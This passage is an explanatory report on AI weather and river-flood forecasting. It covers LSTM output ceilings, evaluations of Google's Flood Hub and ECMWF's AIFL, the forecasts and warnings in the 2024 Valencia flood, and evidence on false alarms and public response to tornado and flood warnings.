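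The seasonal scores also cover only the ensemble's average, which can understate the danger. Suppose 40 members peak at 265 km/h and ten at 185 km/h. The average is 249 km/h, a Category 4 hurricane, although 80% of the members reach Category 5. The average has an even lower peak if the members peak at different times.

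## River-flood models and the largest flow they can predict

Dry soil can absorb most of the rain from a storm, while wet soil lets most of it run into the river, so 100 mm of rain may cause a flood one week and none the next. A river-flood forecast therefore needs a second model to estimate river flow from the weather forecast. That model can miss the peak flow even when the rain forecast is right.

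A catchment, or basin, is the land that drains to a given point on a river. Hydrologists often express flow as a depth of water over the whole catchment, which makes it easy to compare with rain and with other rivers. For example, a flow of 50 cubic metres per second from a catchment of 200 square kilometres equals 21.6 mm a day.

Hydrologists describe the size of a flood by its return period. A river reaches its 10-year flood once in ten years on average, so the chance in any one year is about 10%. To estimate these flows, they fit a curve to the highest flow of each year. A 100-year flood estimated from 40 years of measurements is therefore an extrapolation, and the true value may be quite different.

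### From past weather to river flow

Traditional flood models track water as it fills and drains a set of stores, such as snow, soil and groundwater. The simpler ones, called conceptual models, treat these stores as linked buckets. ECMWF runs a more detailed, physics-based model for the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS).

Most AI flood models use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of neural network designed for sequences. For each day, the LSTM receives the catchment's average rain, temperature and other weather, along with fixed features such as slope, soil type and forest cover. It carries a list of memory values from one day to the next, and updates each of them as follows:

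*c* = *f* × *c*(yesterday) + *i* × *g*

*h* = *o* × tanh(*c*)

Here *c* is the memory value and *g* is the new information from today's weather. The other three letters are gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates each day. The forget gate *f* sets how much of yesterday's memory remains, the input gate *i* sets how much new information enters, and the output gate *o* sets how much of the memory affects today's prediction. After three wet weeks, some memory values can act as a full soil store, although nobody programmed the network to represent soil.

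The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Since *o* is at most 1, the result *h*, called a hidden value, also lies between −1 and 1.

### Why the output has a ceiling

In the standard design, the predicted flow is a weighted sum of the hidden values plus a constant, the bias. After training, the weights and the bias are fixed. Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, show that this puts an upper limit on the prediction:

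largest possible output = bias + sum of the absolute weights

For example, a network might have four hidden values, weights of 3, 2, −1.5 and 0.5, and a bias of 0.2. Its output is largest when the third hidden value is close to −1 and the others are close to 1, which gives 3 + 2 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 7.2. This is the number of standard deviations above the mean flow. If the mean is 2 mm a day and the standard deviation is 4 mm, the network can't predict a flow above 2 + 7.2 × 4 = 30.8 mm a day, however much rain falls.

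The LSTM has a hard limit on the flow it can predict, which anyone with the trained network can calculate without testing the network on floods. Zhang and colleagues inferred a soft cap for AI weather models from the models' errors.

### Why many catchments raise the ceiling

The weights have no fixed limit during training, but they grow only if that reduces the loss. A network trained on one river with modest flows is therefore unlikely to learn large weights. If the training data also include a steep, wet catchment with far higher flows, the weights have to grow to fit them, which also raises the largest flow the network can predict for the first river.

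Kratzert and colleagues measured the effect on 531 US catchments. They trained one LSTM on all the catchments together and a separate one on each, then compared the largest flow each network could predict with ten years of flows it had not trained on. Only 10 daily flows exceeded the shared network's limit. More than 6,000, or about 12 days per river, exceeded the limits of the single-catchment networks, and flood forecasts matter most on those days. The shared network was also more accurate overall, whereas traditional models usually do better when hydrologists fit them to one river at a time.

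Many researchers still train on a single river. Of 150 LSTM papers from 2021 to 2023 that Kratzert and colleagues surveyed, 122 did so.

This is similar to the translocation in GraphCast's forecast for Dubai, because the network uses floods elsewhere to predict a flow that is new for one river. Even if the network can produce a flow that large, it still has to learn when to predict one.

### Testing the limit with invented storms

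In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) tested how large a flow LSTMs can predict, using data from 196 Swiss catchments. They trained five LSTMs, each with 64 hidden values, on ten years of data. The largest flow the models could predict averaged 73 mm a day, although the training data included 66 days above that level, among them a flood of 183 mm a day in August 2005. The models trained on each of those days 20 times, so missing examples can't explain the limit. These days made up only about 0.01% of the data, and the researchers suspect that fitting them would have made predictions worse on ordinary days. They also point to squared error and noisy measurements, but couldn't separate these causes.

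The team then replaced the rain on 201 days of heavy rain in 25 of the catchments with amounts expected once in 50, 100 or 300 years. For comparison, they ran a hybrid model, in which an LSTM sets the parameters of 16 copies of a conceptual model. The conceptual part accounts for all the water, so extra rain must either be stored in the catchment or leave it.

The highest flow the LSTMs predicted was 60 mm a day, for a storm of 304 mm. Five days of rain at 1,000 mm a day, more than any place in Switzerland has recorded in a whole year, didn't raise that maximum. In the three cases with the strongest response, the 300-year storm had 39% more rain than the 50-year storm, but the LSTMs' predicted flow rose by only 6%, while the hybrid's rose by 51%. Hydrologists would normally expect a larger share of the rain to run off as the ground fills with water, but in the LSTMs' predictions that share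 fell.

The practical limit was lower than the calculated ceiling partly because of the gates. In most of the one-day storms, the input gate blocked much of the extra rain or the forget gate discarded much of the earlier memory, so the hidden values never all reached their extremes at the same time.

| Network | Highest flow in training data (mm a day) | Calculated ceiling | Highest flow predicted |
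|---|---|---|---|
| 64 hidden values, Swiss data | 183 | 73 | 60 |
| 256 hidden values, Swiss data | 183 | 120 | 76 |
| 64 hidden values, Swiss and US data | 299 | 115 | 84 |
| 256 hidden values, Swiss and US data | 299 | 193 | 110 |

A larger network and more training catchments both helped, but even the best combination fell far short of the highest flow in its training data. Putting more weight on the largest errors during training raised the calculated ceiling from 73 to 110 mm, but the prediction for the most extreme case rose only from 60 to 63 mm. The calculated ceiling alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a network will predict an extreme flood.

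These storms never happened, so nobody can check the predictions against measured flows. The hybrid's steady response comes largely from its built-in assumptions, and it too never predicted more than 144 mm a day. With the real rain from the same 201 days, the LSTMs had a smaller typical error than the hybrid, 1.08 mm a day compared with 1.22 mm. The experiment gives good reason not to use a plain LSTM to design a dam, but it doesn't show that the hybrid would have forecast those 201 days better.

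### Floods left out of the training data

An earlier experiment was more favourable to LSTMs. In *Deep learning rainfall-runoff predictions of extreme events*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) left extreme floods out of the training data and tested whether an LSTM could predict them. It remained fairly accurate compared with a conceptual model and the US National Water Model. According to Baste and colleagues, it beat one of these models on the most extreme events and was only slightly worse than the other. Forcing the network to conserve water made its predictions of extremes worse, so physical constraints don't always help.

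The two results are compatible. A flood can be extreme for its own river and still be well below the largest flow that a network trained on hundreds of other rivers can predict. Nearly all the flows in the test by Kratzert and colleagues were well below that limit. Baste and colleagues tested their networks under much more extreme conditions and had trained them on fewer catchments. They also describe a later repeat of the 2022 test, in which a hybrid model did slightly better on the most extreme floods and the LSTM did not predict the very high values that the other models did.

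### Google's Flood Hub

Flood Hub is Google's public website for flood forecasts. Its river forecasts cover 100 countries and about 700 million people, according to Madhyamam's *Google expands AI flood forecasting to cover 100 countries, enhances accuracy*. In 2026 Google added flash-flood forecasts, which use a different method that draws on news reports (Wittenberg, 2026, *Google uses news reports, AI to forecast flash flooding*).

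Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2023) presented the first global version of the river model in *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts*. They scored it on floods with return periods of up to ten years. For 5-year floods, the median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.42. A model that caught 42% of floods and was right in 42% of its flood forecasts would get that score.

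In *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026) reassessed the same model with data from 5,065 river gauges and objected to two scoring choices. First, Google's researchers calculated flood thresholds separately for the model and the real river. If the 10-year flood is 500 cubic metres per second in reality but 400 in the model, a forecast of 420 counts as a 10-year flood. Second, they counted a forecast as correct if it was within two days of the flood. Li and colleagues applied the real river's threshold to both the model and the river, and counted a forecast as correct only if it matched the day of the flood. They also added rarer floods, pooling events from all rivers because only about 260 of them had a 100-year flood in the data.

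| Flood | Missed, Google's scoring | False alarms, Google's scoring | Missed, stricter scoring | False alarms, stricter scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year | 66% | 68% | 94% | 93% |
| 50-year | 79% | 79% | 95% | 98% |
| 100-year | 86% | 83% | 94% | 99% |

The false-alarm columns give the share of predicted floods that didn't happen. All the figures are for nowcasts, which estimate today's flow from weather that has already occurred. Errors in rain forecasts therefore can't explain the figures, though errors in estimates of past rain may.

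The stricter scoring is harsh in some ways. If a flood peaks just before midnight and the model predicts it just after, the forecast counts as both a miss and a false alarm, like the double penalty for a misplaced storm. Also, a flood service that knew the model underestimated flows would base its warnings on the model's own threshold. But two days is a generous margin for a nowcast, and even with Google's scoring the model detected only about one in seven 100-year floods. The model still outperformed GloFAS under both kinds of threshold. Li and colleagues point out that many national services have locally fitted models that are better than GloFAS, so beating it doesn't show that a model is ready for use there.

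Flood Hub now runs a newer version, which Cohen, Amira and colleagues (2026) describe in *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*. It was trained on data from nearly 16,000 gauges instead of 5,680, and it takes rain forecasts from both HRES and GraphCast. It also predicts a probability distribution for the flow, which can give some probability to very high flows, so the simple ceiling formula doesn't apply directly. But the distribution's parameters are still calculated from bounded hidden values, so its average, which the team used for scoring, presumably has a limit too.

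In a test on 1,223 rivers, the new version's forecasts six days ahead were about as good as the old version's nowcasts for rivers whose gauge data was used in training. For other rivers, the gain was one day. The test used the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which compares a model's squared error with that of always predicting the river's mean flow. A perfect model scores 1, and one no better than the mean scores 0. Ordinary days dominate this score, and reviewers of *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* asked for results on flood peaks, missed floods and false alarms. They also worried that the predicted peaks may be too low, because adding GraphCast's forecasts improved the timing of the predicted flows but made them vary less.

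### ECMWF's AIFL

AIFL is ECMWF's LSTM for river flow. Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (*AIFL*, 2026) trained it on weather from ERA5-Land, a land-surface version of ERA5, and flows from 18,588 catchments, then trained it further on IFS weather forecasts for 2,010 of those catchments. They tested it on 2,003 rivers from 2021 to 2024, using weather forecasts made one day ahead. A predicted flood counted as correct only if it fell on the same day as the observed one. Like Li and colleagues, they tried two kinds of threshold.

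| Flood | Caught, model's own threshold | False alarms, model's own threshold | Caught, river's threshold | False alarms, river's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-year | 39% | 15% | 50% | 58% |
| 5-year | 14% | 14% | 35% | 63% |
| 10-year | 0% | 0% | 25% | 71% |
| 20-year | 0% | 0% | 0% | 88% |

ECMWF's web article *AIFL* (2026) reports "zero false alarms" for all return periods up to 50 years, but the paper reports about 15% false alarms for the more common floods. For the rarer floods, the model detected none and raised no false alarms, most likely because it raised no alarms at all.

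The zeros are hard to interpret. With the river's threshold, 12% of the alerts for 20-year floods were correct, which would be impossible if the model had caught none. The figures may therefore be typical values across rivers instead of totals. According to the paper's conclusion, AIFL also caught a third of 50-year floods, which contradicts the paper's table. It is safest to conclude that AIFL misses most floods above the 5-year level.

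AIFL's 10-year and 20-year floods are on average about 10% smaller than the real ones, and about a third smaller on the worst 12% of rivers. The ceiling may not be the main reason. AIFL has 1,024 hidden values and was trained on nearly a hundred times as many catchments as the Swiss networks, so its ceiling is probably much higher. Taccari and colleagues attribute the underestimate to training with squared error, which smooths the peaks.

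### How errors in rain and flow add up

An error in the rain forecast usually causes a larger percentage error in the river-flow forecast. Suppose 200 mm of rain falls on a small catchment in a day, the soil absorbs the first 40 mm, and the other 160 mm reaches the river that day. If the weather model forecasts only 120 mm of rain, because it smooths the peak or was trained on rain data that were too low, a perfect river model predicts a flow of 80 mm. The rain forecast is 40% too low, and the flow forecast is 50% too low. If the river model also can't predict more than 60 mm, the flow forecast falls to 60 mm.

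Suppose the flood threshold is 100 mm. Correcting only the rain leaves the forecast at 60 mm, and correcting only the river model raises it to 80 mm. Developers who tested one correction at a time would get no warning from either, although the two together would give the right answer.

Storm Henk, which caused floods in Belgium in January 2024, shows how errors in a rain forecast carry into a flood forecast. At Straimont, the river peaked at 56.5 cubic metres per second on 3 January. AIFL's forecast from 27 December missed the peak because the IFS had predicted too little rain, and too late. From six days ahead, with better rain forecasts, AIFL predicted a clear flood, at first of about 50 cubic metres per second. The flood was about a 1-in-5-year event by the river's own record. ECMWF's article describes it as roughly a 1-in-20-year event, based on the model's thresholds, which are unusually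 low at this station.

Across all the test rivers, AIFL's median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency fell from 0.53 with weather forecasts made one day ahead to below zero with forecasts made more than five days ahead. The average size of the predicted flows hardly changed, and most of the decline in efficiency came from poor timing.

A river model can learn to correct consistent errors in the rain forecast. On the Hokitika River in New Zealand, IFS rain was too heavy, and the extra training on IFS forecasts brought AIFL's flows down to about the right level. Across all the rivers, this training greatly improved some of the worst predictions but made the median slightly worse. The correction is specific to one weather model, so a flood service that switched to an AI weather model with weaker rain peaks would need to retrain the river model. There are also too few extreme floods for the river model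 to learn a reliable correction for them.

### Rivers with little data

Despite these faults, AI models can improve forecasts for rivers that nobody measures. A traditional model needs local flow records to fit well, while an LSTM can apply what it learned from similar catchments elsewhere. But the gains are smaller than on rivers with gauges, as Google's one extra day shows. Dry regions also remain difficult. Among the continents in AIFL's test, Africa had the lowest median score.

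A limit on predicted flow also matters less if the warning threshold is low. In the example above, the forecast was 60 mm and the real flow was 160 mm, so a service with a 50 mm threshold would still have issued a warning. Many schemes that release aid before a flood use fairly low thresholds for this reason. Li and colleagues reply that some of these schemes, including one in Zambia, use the 20-year flood as their threshold, and that emergency services need to know how large a flood will be to decide whom to evacuate first. A forecast of 60 mm might lead them to close the riverside roads but leave people in their homes.

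## Valencia, October 2024: from rain forecast to public alert

On 29 October 2024, floods killed about 230 people in eastern Spain, most of them in Valencia. For days, forecasters had expected extreme rain, and Spain's weather agency, AEMET, issued its first red warning that morning. The regional authorities sent an alert to mobile phones just after 8 pm, when rising water had already stranded some residents, according to LEAP's *Lessons from Valencia's Deadly Floods and the Role of AI*, a summary of a panel discussion among local researchers.

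No AI weather model caused this failure. AEMET bases its forecasts on physics-based models, according to Spain's Real Academia de Ciencias, and ECMWF did not put its own AI model into daily operation until February 2025. But the physics-based forecasts for Valencia had a fault common in AI forecasts of heavy rain. They placed the rain in the right region but predicted far too little at the peak. The flood therefore shows how such a forecast affects a warning, whichever kind of model produces it.

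### A storm far beyond the local record

A *dana*, the Spanish forecasters' term for a low-pressure system that has broken away from the main westerly winds, stayed near the Strait of Gibraltar and drew in warm, moist air from the Mediterranean. Thunderstorms followed one another along the same line for hours. *Human-induced climate change amplification on storm dynamics*, by Calvo-Sancho, Díaz-Fernández and colleagues, reports that 771.8 mm of rain fell in 16 hours at Turís, inland from the city of Valencia, including a Spanish record of 184.6 mm in one hour. Of that, 616.8 mm fell between 15:00 and 20:00, according to AEMET's *Estudio sobre la situación de lluvias intensas, localmente torrenciales y persistentes* (2024). The town's previous wettest day, in records that go back to 1914 with gaps, had brought 230 mm.

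The Júcar river basin authority estimated return periods of more than 2,000 years for the rain in the worst-hit areas (CHJ, 2024). A century of data is too short to measure such a figure, so it mainly means that the local records held nothing similar. The province had a precedent, though, since the coastal town of Oliva recorded 817 mm in a day in 1987.

### What the forecasts said

AEMET first mentioned a possible *dana* on 20 October, nine days before the floods. By the 24th, its national forecast named the Mediterranean area, especially the east coast, as the likely place for heavy rain. ECMWF's ensemble gave a similar signal. Its Extreme Forecast Index compares the ensemble with the model's own climate for the place and season, and a value near 1 means almost all members are extreme. The index was 0.7 to 0.8 six days ahead and close to 1 four days ahead, according to Gascón, Magnusson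 and colleagues in *Extreme precipitation in Spain's Valencia region*.

The rainfall amounts were forecast less accurately. The table combines ECMWF's figures with the public notices in AEMET's *Informe sobre el episodio meteorológico de precipitaciones torrenciales y persistentes* (2024).

| Forecast for 29 October | Highest local rain |
|---|---|
| AEMET notice, 27 October | More than 150 mm in 24 hours |
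| AEMET notice, 28 October | 120–150 mm or more in 12–24 hours |
| IFS, 9 km grid, started 28 October | 150–200 mm in 24 hours |
| Harmonie-Arome, 2.5 km grid, started 28 October | 175–250 mm in 24 hours |
| AEMET notice, 29 October | 150–180 mm or more in 12–24 hours |
| Measured over an area about 15 km square | 500–800 mm in 24 hours |

The IFS figure comes from the control forecast, the ensemble member that starts from the unaltered analysis. Its peak rainfall was roughly a fifth to two-fifths of what fell. Harmonie-Arome, AEMET's regional model, did only slightly better, although its grid is fine enough to put about six cells across the wettest area, so resolution can't be the whole explanation. Gascón and colleagues also point to simplified physics and the difficulty of simulating thunderstorms. The IFS also kept the rain too close to the coast, and Harmonie-Arome put the peak too far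 inland.

ECMWF's statistical correction, ecPoint, didn't recover the missing rain either. It adjusts each ensemble member according to the type of weather in it, using errors from past cases. Gascón and colleagues applied it to forecasts that started early on 29 October, for a box about 18 km wide southwest of the city. For the twelve hours up to 19:00 local time, which included most of the downpour at Turís, it hardly changed the raw totals. For the next twelve hours, it cut them by about half. The IFS usually forecasts slightly too much rain, so a correction based on its usual errors was unlikely to raise these totals. The researchers also found that the model tends to forecast too little rain when the air near the ground is very humid, as it was that day, and a future version of ecPoint could use this.

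### What an AI model might have shown

No published test seems to compare AI weather models' rain forecasts for this storm with gauge measurements, giving amounts and lead times. The closest evidence comes from a study of how climate change affected the event, *A Multimethod Attribution Analysis of Spain's 2024 Extreme Precipitation Event* (Barriopedro, Jiménez-Esteve et al., 2025). CSIC (2025), Spain's national research council, reports that AI models reproduced the storm several days ahead when researchers started them from the preceding weather. According to *The October 2024 extreme precipitation event over Valencia* (Campos, Grayson et al., 2026), the study compared AI forecasts for today's climate with versions for a cooler one and found up to 20% more rain today. A model can be good enough for that comparison and still forecast only a small fraction of the actual peak rainfall.

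*Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) uses the flood as one of its case studies of an AI river model that forecasts one to five days ahead. It compares the forecasts with a reconstruction by the European Flood Awareness System, which is itself model output, so the case provides little evidence about the accuracy of rain forecasts or how well the river model predicts measured flow.

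An AI ensemble might well have identified the region at risk. During Storm Boris, which flooded central Europe in September 2024, ECMWF found that its experimental AI ensemble gave a steadier signal of extreme rain than the IFS ensemble, even on a very coarse grid. Forecasting the peak rainfall would have been harder. If the wettest 15 km square averaged 600 mm and its surroundings 150 mm, a 28 km grid cell containing that square would average about 280 mm, so even a perfect forecast on the usual AI grid would show less than half of the peak. Smoothing and the underestimated rainfall in ERA5 would probably lower the forecast further. A lack of similar storms in the training data may have mattered less than the local record suggests, because the usual training period includes the Oliva storm of 1987, though its rainfall may be much too weak in ERA5.

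In *Impact of AIFS and GFS Initialization on WRF Operational Forecasts* (2026), Arasa Agudo and colleagues used AI forecasts to generate Spanish weather warnings for three storms in March and April 2025. They report that AIFS underestimated wind gusts by 13 to 25 km/h on average and, with AEMET's thresholds, produced almost no gust warnings. When they used the same AIFS forecasts to drive WRF, the regional physics-based model, warnings appeared where the worst weather occurred. They didn't score AIFS's own rain forecasts, so the results are only weak evidence about rain warnings.

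### 29 October, hour by hour

The most detailed record of the day is a log from MITECO (2024), the national ministry that oversees both AEMET and the CHJ. The regional government, which is responsible for emergencies, has been in dispute with the ministry over the flood, so the log is one party's account. The table's data on calls, emails and river flow come from the log, and its data on warnings come from AEMET's report. The Rambla del Poyo is a seasonal river that runs from the hills around Chiva to the suburbs south of Valencia.

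| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:36 | AEMET issues a red warning for the southern coast, valid until noon |
| 09:41 | AEMET issues red warnings for the northern coast and northern interior, valid until 18:00 |
| 12:07 | The CHJ emails the regional authorities that the Poyo reached 264 m³/s at 11:40 and is rising |
| 16:13 | The CHJ emails that the Poyo was down to 28.7 m³/s at 15:50 and is falling |
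| 16:23 | AEMET tells regional civil protection by phone of a very slow storm bringing more than 100 mm in an hour |
| 17:49 | AEMET extends the red warning for the northern coast to 20:00 |
| 18:05 | The CHJ declares that the Forata dam, on another river, is at risk of failing |
| 18:43 | The CHJ emails that the Poyo reached 1,686 m³/s at 18:40 and is rising |
| Just after 20:00 | The regional authorities send the phone alert |

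The Poyo's flow grew nearly sixtyfold in under three hours, and the flood later destroyed the flow gauge. Little rain had fallen in suburbs such as Paiporta, where the damage was among the worst, so residents could not tell from the weather outside that a flood was coming.

### Where responsibility is contested

The log lists no message about the Poyo's flow between 16:13 and 18:43, when the river rose. Those who blame the national side can cite this gap. But during that gap AEMET called at 16:23, and the CHJ emailed seven automatic alerts for heavy rain at Chiva and in the Poyo's basin, which critics of the regional government can cite.

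Calls between AEMET and the regional authorities went unanswered on both sides. AEMET's forecaster missed two from regional civil protection, at 16:13 and 16:14, while arranging new warnings with a colleague, and rang back within ten minutes. At 18:09 and 18:10 AEMET tried two regional numbers to report the longer red warning, and nobody answered. Officials also had a serious competing concern in the Forata dam, whose failure could have caused a second disaster. MITECO's log records when the agencies sent messages, but not who read them or what officials discussed before they sent the alert.

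Academic researchers blame a wider range of causes. Those on LEAP's panel cited poor coordination between national and regional authorities, along with flood sensors that failed in the high water. *The Valencia DANA* attributes the devastation mainly to the population's lack of a culture of risk, construction in unsuitable places, and "horrible" management of the emergency. These are researchers' judgements, not court findings, and they don't establish how much blame any one office bears.

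### What depended on the amount of rain

The forecast amount mattered most on the evening before. AEMET's red level in this region starts at 180 mm in twelve hours. At 22:48 on 28 October, AEMET expected 140 mm in the interior and 80 mm on the coast, so it had an orange warning in place for the interior and a yellow one for the coast. A confident forecast of 300 mm would have justified a red warning that night, nearly eleven hours before the main red warnings and early enough for schools and employers to tell people to stay at home. AEMET issued the first red warning at 07:36, partly because gauges had already measured extreme rain.

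From 09:41, a higher rainfall forecast couldn't have changed the warning's colour, because red is the top of the scale. Forecasts of 200 mm and 700 mm both produce a red warning. A larger number might still have changed how people understood the warning, because once the soil is saturated, nearly all the extra rain runs into the river.

By the afternoon, officials no longer needed a rain forecast to know that something exceptional was happening. The phone alert went out more than three and a half hours after AEMET reported 100 mm of rain in an hour, and about 80 minutes after the email giving the Poyo's flow as 1,686 m³/s. A better weather model would not have directly shortened either delay.

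They did need to know where the water would go, which a rain forecast doesn't show by itself. In the call at 16:23, regional staff asked whether the storm was heading for Valencia. The forecaster replied that it was passing west of the city, very close but not overhead. That was a fair description of the rain, but the danger to the suburbs came from rain falling to the west. Recognizing that danger required a river forecast or someone who knew the basin well.

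### Why a weak peak leaves room to wait

Forecasters can be almost certain that a region will flood without knowing which towns will be hit. Suppose a storm is sure to flood one of ten small basins, each equally likely, so that any one basin has a 10% chance of flooding. If officials alert all ten, nine of the alerts will be false alarms. They could wait for the river gauges to show which basin is flooding, but on a river like the Poyo that may leave only an hour or two.

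A low forecast peak makes waiting look even more reasonable. Amounts of 150 to 180 mm meant a bad day, but one like those the area had seen before, since Turís had received 230 mm in 2000. The Poyo then fell to about a ninth of its late-morning flow, which could easily have looked like the end of the emergency. The red warnings for the northern coast and interior were due to end at 18:00, and just before noon AEMET had said by phone that the heaviest rain should fall south of the city. An official inclined to wait could therefore find support in the forecasts and, for a while, in the measurements, though this does not excuse a late alert when the region was already under a red warning.

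A forecast of 500 mm would have removed much of that support, even with the wrong basin under the peak. An ensemble could also have helped if a few members had shown such amounts, provided that somebody passed them on. AEMET's public notices gave the likely local maximum and not the worst plausible one. (The agency did add a probability: LEAP reports that two days ahead it put the chance of torrential rain at 70%.)

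Problems after the forecast can leave more people in danger than errors in the forecast itself. Suppose that forecasters see a flood coming 90% of the time, that officials then send an alert early enough in 80% of cases, that it reaches 80% of the people at risk, and that 60% of those people know what to do and do it. About 35% of the people at risk get to safety because of the warning. A perfect forecast would raise that to 38%. Keeping the original forecast but getting 80% of the people reached to respond correctly, instead of 60%, would raise it to 46%. In Valencia, the response could have improved in this way, because many residents didn't grasp how serious the danger was and some didn't know what to do when the alert came.

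This calculation undervalues the forecast because it treats the steps as independent. A forecast with a realistic peak may also lead officials to send the alert sooner and residents to take it seriously. If it raised the share of timely alerts from 80% to 95% as well, the total would again reach about 46%.

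## Missed warnings, false alarms and public trust: evidence from tornado warnings

In Valencia, the phone alert came too late for many residents. A weather service can avoid such failures by warning earlier and on weaker evidence, but it will then issue more false alarms. How readily it should warn depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and on whether people stop responding after too many false alarms.

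### When a warning is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability of the event, *C* the cost of acting on a warning, and *L* the loss that acting would prevent. Without a warning, the expected loss is *pL*. With a warning that everyone follows, the cost is *C* whether or not the event happens. Warning is therefore cheaper on average if *C* is less than *pL*, which gives the rule already applied to the valley that floods one day in ten:

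*p* > *C*/*L*

If closing a town's schools and low-lying roads costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 20 units when the river floods, the threshold for warning is a 1/20, or 5%, chance of a flood. If the true chance is 10% but the model gives 3%, the service doesn't warn. Over 100 such days, about ten floods would cause a total of 200 units in preventable losses, whereas warning every time would have cost 100.

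The model's error changes the decision here because the warning threshold lies between the forecast and the true probability. If the true chance were 40% and the model gave 12%, the forecast would be further off but the service would still warn. A service that knows its model gives 3% when the true chance is 10% can correct for the error, which is why calibration matters so much for rare events. The worst case is an ensemble in which every member falls short of the danger level, as happened with the raw IFS ensemble for about two in five of the heat records of 2022. The forecast probability is then zero, so the rule never leads to a warning, however large the loss.

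### The false alarms that a sensible rule produces

As in the valley, following the rule on these 100 days produces about 90 false alarms. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) makes the same point with Aesop's fable. In its example, six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they run to the flock, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. Responding costs $60 and an attack would cost $600, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of a wolf. As many as 90% of his shouts could then be false alarms, even if he judged the odds perfectly, but the villagers in the story stopped responding after two or three.

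The simple rule ignores how people respond to warnings. To include this, suppose a town has 100 days with a 10% chance of flooding and ten days with an 80% chance, with the same costs as before. The table compares the policies. "Compliance" is the share of people who act on a warning.

| Policy | False alarms | Compliance | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | 0 | – | 360 |
| Warn on all 110 days | 92 | 100% | 110 |
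| Warn on all 110 days | 92 | 50% | 235 |
| Warn only on the ten high-risk days | 2 | 90% | 225 |

If everyone always complied, warning on all 110 days would be by far the best policy. If the false alarms cut compliance to 50%, the town would do slightly better with ten warnings that most people follow. The two policies do equally well at 54% compliance.

Roulston and Smith work out a more general version. In one case, they assume that compliance equals the warning threshold, so a service that warns at 30% and above gets 30% compliance. If acting costs almost nothing compared with the loss, and all forecast probabilities are equally common, the best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%. The simple rule would put it near zero. At the time, the UK Met Office used a 60% threshold for its early warnings.

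But a high threshold doesn't help much with rare events. Forecasts of them are rarely confident, so if people respond only to near-certainty, raising the threshold reduces the expected cost by less than 5%. Roulston and Smith admit that the link between false alarms and compliance, on which all of this depends, is poorly understood.

### Do false alarms cost lives?

Much of the evidence on that link comes from tornado warnings in the United States. The National Weather Service (NWS) issues many of them, and about three in four are false alarms. Human forecasters base the warnings on radar and spotters' reports, so the studies concern how people react to warnings, not how AI models perform. They mostly use the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that are not followed by an event.

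*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared areas with different false-alarm ratios, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries. The effect on casualties was about as large as that of warning lead time. Simmons and Sutter conclude that the NWS could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

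This is the most worrying result for anyone who hopes to prevent missed warnings by warning more often. The evidence is indirect, though, because casualty figures don't show who heard a warning or how they responded. Areas with many false alarms may also be more dangerous for reasons the analysis didn't account for.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 residents of 17 counties within about a month of a tornado or tornado warning and asked what they had done (*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, 2015). People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. Based on their coefficients, a ratio ten percentage points higher corresponds to about 18% lower odds of taking any such action and about 39% lower odds of sheltering.

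Although the study includes 804 interviews, each county has only one false-alarm ratio, so the comparison rests on at most 17 different values. Anything else that differed between those counties could have produced the result. Only 11% of the sampled households responded. Trainor and colleagues themselves urge caution in interpreting the findings.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people reported taking action. After a false alarm, people mostly felt relief and gratitude, and 58% said they would be more likely to follow future warnings, though 38% said they would second-guess them. But the ratios averaged almost 90%, and for about 30% of participants every recent warning in their county had been a false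 alarm. The surveys therefore couldn't show how people behave where most warnings come true.

People also have little idea how often warnings are false alarms. Lim and colleagues' participants estimated the false-alarm ratio at 39% on average, and their estimates were unrelated to the actual ratios. Trainor and colleagues also found no clear link between perceived and actual ratios. This makes a large cry-wolf effect harder to explain, although people could react to the last few warnings without being able to estimate the ratio.

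Some people don't shelter from tornadoes because they have nowhere safe to go, and fewer false alarms would not change that. Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk*, interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that struck Georgia on the same day in 2017. The survivors had followed the threat and tried to respond to it, but many had no safe place within reach. The tornadoes killed 16 people, 11 of them in two manufactured-home parks without storm shelters.

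The estimates are too uncertain to set a warning threshold. In the flood example, warning on all 110 days raises the false-alarm ratio from 20% to 84%. If Trainor and colleagues' estimate for any protective action held over that whole range, compliance would fall from 90% to about 72%, and warning on all 110 days would still be the better policy. With their estimate for sheltering, compliance would fall below 30%, and it would be better to warn only on the ten high-risk days.

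### Flood warnings in Japan

Recent studies of Japanese flood warnings are just as divided. Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025), in *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties*, analysed the 2018 floods in 127 municipalities. Municipalities with higher false-alarm ratios had more people killed or injured and larger property losses. However, the researchers had ratios only for four prefectures and gave each municipality its prefecture's ratio, so the 127 cases contain only four different values. The ratios also come from the 2018 floods themselves, and the analysis assumes that warnings had performed the same way before then.

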